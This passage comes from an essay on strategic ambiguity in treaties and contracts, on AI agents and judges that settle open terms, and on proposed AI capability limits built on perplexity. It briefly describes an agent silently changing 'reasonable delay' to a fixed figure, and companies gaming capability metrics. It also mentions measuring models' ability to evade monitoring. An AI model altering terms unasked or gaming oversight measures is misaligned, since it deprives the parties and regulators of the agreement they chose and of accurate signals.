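These three cases are famous partly because the agreements survived in some form, so they are a poor sample. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna compared ceasefires between states since the Second World War and found that peace lasted longer after agreements with stronger provisions, such as demilitarized zones, outside guarantees and joint commissions for disputes. This held even after she allowed for how destructive the war had been and how decisively one side had won. But she measured the strength of the provisions, and an agreement with strong provisions can still contain a deliberately vague clause.

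The geographer Itay Fischhendler studied the ambiguity in the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. The treaty fixed how much water each side would get but did not specify how they would share a shortage, which made the treaty easier to defend at home. In the drought of 1999, Israel proposed to cut its deliveries and Jordan protested. They reached a compromise and the treaty survived, but a clause on drought might have prevented the crisis.

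One treaty cannot establish a rule, and it is hard to compare an ambiguous agreement with what would have happened without it. Parties choose ambiguity when they cannot agree on clear words, so the alternative was often no agreement at all. The joint commissions in Fortna's study suggest that, as a precaution, parties can set up a body to handle a dispute at the same time as they postpone it.

### Vague terms in business contracts

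Companies also leave terms open on purpose. When one company agrees to buy another, the sale can take months to complete, and the contract usually lets the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change". The lawyers could write a number instead, such as a 20% fall in earnings. In *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, Albert Choi and George Triantis (2010) ask why lawyers often choose the vague term.

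Parties leave terms vague partly to save money. A vague term costs less to write but more to litigate, so it suits unlikely events. Suppose a buyer and a seller disagree about who should bear losses from a port strike, and their contract is worth 40,000 EUR to them jointly. Settling the question now costs 2,000 EUR in lawyers' time and carries a 10% chance that the talks collapse, an expected loss of another 4,000 EUR. Writing "the parties will share losses reasonably" costs 200 EUR, but a strike would then lead to a dispute that costs 25,000 EUR.

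| Chance of a strike | Expected cost of settling it now | Expected cost of leaving it open |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,000 EUR | 1,450 EUR |
| 10% | 6,000 EUR | 2,700 EUR |
| 30% | 6,000 EUR | 7,700 EUR |

The two costs are equal when the chance of a strike is about 23%. Agents that negotiate and draft almost for free would lower that point only to 16%, because they wouldn't necessarily reach agreement more easily and the talks could still collapse.

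Choi and Triantis also argue that the cost of litigation can be useful because it screens out weak claims. Suppose going to court costs a buyer 2 million EUR and it has an even chance of winning. It will sue only if escaping the purchase is worth more than 4 million, so it won't use a small setback as an excuse to back out. A vague standard can also motivate the seller. With a fixed earnings trigger, the seller can cut research or maintenance to keep earnings above the line. Under "material adverse change", a court can look at the whole business, so the seller has reason to look after all of it. The standard is very hard for buyers to meet, though. Delaware's courts, which handle many of these cases, first released a buyer on this ground in 2018.

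An appointed model that decides disputes for a few cents would remove the screening of low-value claims. The parties could restore it with a deposit that the buyer loses if its claim fails. If the buyer has an even chance of winning, a deposit of 4 million EUR again makes a claim worthwhile only when more than 4 million EUR is at stake. Unlike legal fees, a lost deposit goes to the other side.

### What a checker does to an open term

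A checker cannot leave such a question unanswered. If *T* is the set of territories that Israel captured and *W* is the set it has left, a programmer who had to formalize the withdrawal clause could write

*T* ⊆ *W* (it has left all of them) or *T* ∩ *W* ≠ ∅ (it has left at least one).

After Israel left Sinai, the second condition was true and the first was false. A programmer could add a third verdict, "undecided", but the escrowed money would still have to be somewhere. The travel contract returns it to the family after 30 days, so a clause that stayed undecided would favor the family, much as delay favored whoever held the land after 1967.

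Letting an appointed judge interpret the term does not always keep it ambiguous either. If the judge is a fixed model with a fixed prompt, each agent can ask it about a port strike before signing. Both would then know its probable answer, and the side it would rule against might refuse to sign. Testing the judge in advance is good practice when the parties want a shared meaning, but it removes the ambiguity they need when they have agreed to leave a disagreement unresolved. If they instead name a human arbitrator only when a dispute arises, the outcome stays uncertain.

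Language models can also settle the meaning of an open term without anyone asking them to. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* defines ambiguity collapse as a model choosing one of a term's several legitimate readings, bypassing the people who would normally debate it. For example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue to comply with a law requiring it to remove books that depict "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case under that law, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show that.

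People and institutions also often settle ambiguities, but the paper gives three reasons why models differ. One model answers the same kind of question for very many users, people tend to take its confident prose as final, and there is usually no identifiable author or procedure for contesting the result. Courts can avoid settling more than they must, for example by ruling narrowly or declining to decide a case before it is ripe. A model that has to fill in a field has no such option unless somebody provides one.

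The most relevant risk for an agreement is what the paper calls coalition fracture. Shared words can hold a group together because they are vague. The protest slogan "we are the 99%", for example, united people angry about debt, housing and wages. Once a system fixes the meaning, the members discover they never agreed. The paper also cites work on machine learning in criminal justice, where a program needs one explicit objective, so policymakers have to state trade-offs they had left unspoken.

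An agent that helps draft a contract could do the same damage. The "formalizer" that Ciliberto and colleagues proposed for the travel contract would probably have asked Sinn Féin and the unionists what would happen if the IRA kept its weapons for two years. That kind of question is sensible for a hotel booking, but in April 1998 it might have ended the talks. An agent could also change "reasonable delay" to "a delay of up to five days" while tidying up a clause, and one side might notice only after signing.

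The paper is conceptual, so its evidence for these harms is mostly examples, but it cites an experiment on how models read open terms. Researchers had a panel of independently trained models apply the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models, and the panel disagreed about what benefits humanity in 85% of scenarios. The researchers treated this as noise and suggested narrowing the rules until the disagreement disappeared. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* argues that the disagreement reflects real moral differences, which a unanimous panel would only have hidden.

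The right view for a contract depends on what the parties wanted. If they thought they had agreed on "delivered", disagreement between models is a warning that the term needs a narrower rule. If they left "share losses reasonably" open on purpose, they need to tell their agents. They can mark the clause as deliberately open, instruct the agents not to interpret it, and keep it out of every condition that the checker uses to release money. They should also specify who holds any disputed sum until people settle the question.

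### A precise limit on the wrong quantity

AI companies are now debating the opposite approach, replacing a loose commitment with a number. Several of them promised in a White House accord to establish standards and best practices for safety, according to a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), then proposed a measure that such standards could use. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how capable AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up.

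The measure is based on how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of *N* tokens, log-perplexity is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call this quantity the pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

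Pachocki published scores for 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that developers commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

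Two companies could sign such a limit and mean different things by it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total of 100 on the logarithmic scale, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 180. Their scores are 100/130 = 0.77 and 100/180 = 0.56, so only the second has crossed a limit of 0.70. This resembles the Mars orbiter's confusion of units, and dividing by the number of characters instead would fix it. Defenders of the proposal replied that such adjustments are easy. The test text is a harder problem because it comes from OpenAI's own code, so other companies cannot run the same test unless OpenAI shares it.

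Even a perfectly defined score may not be what the parties want to limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls the loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own figures, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes them in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

The loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback on tasks such as writing code. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, yet it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

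A company could also change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. This would cost it almost nothing, and it resembles the seller cutting maintenance to stay above an earnings trigger. Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites Anthropic's reply that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods.

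These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki also mentioned "other measurements". Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other measures, although he agrees that a company could do it deliberately. Mowshowitz would start by following each company's own trend, which does not require scores that are comparable across companies. But his reading of the same data supports Kaplan. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and differ little in loss, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

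A different test would still leave a gap between the measure and its purpose. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every available measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore try to limit the computing power that companies spend on improving AI, and accept that the boundaries of "capabilities activities" are unclear. They would rather count harmless work as "capabilities" than miss work that speeds up AI. They want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way, even when companies relabel their activities to avoid it.

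Besides loss, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. An agreement that used all four measures would also have to specify how they combine. If a company must stop when any one exceeds its limit, it could keep going only by manipulating every measure over its limit, but a single misleading score could stop a harmless model. If it must stop only when all four exceed their limits, it could keep going by manipulating just one.
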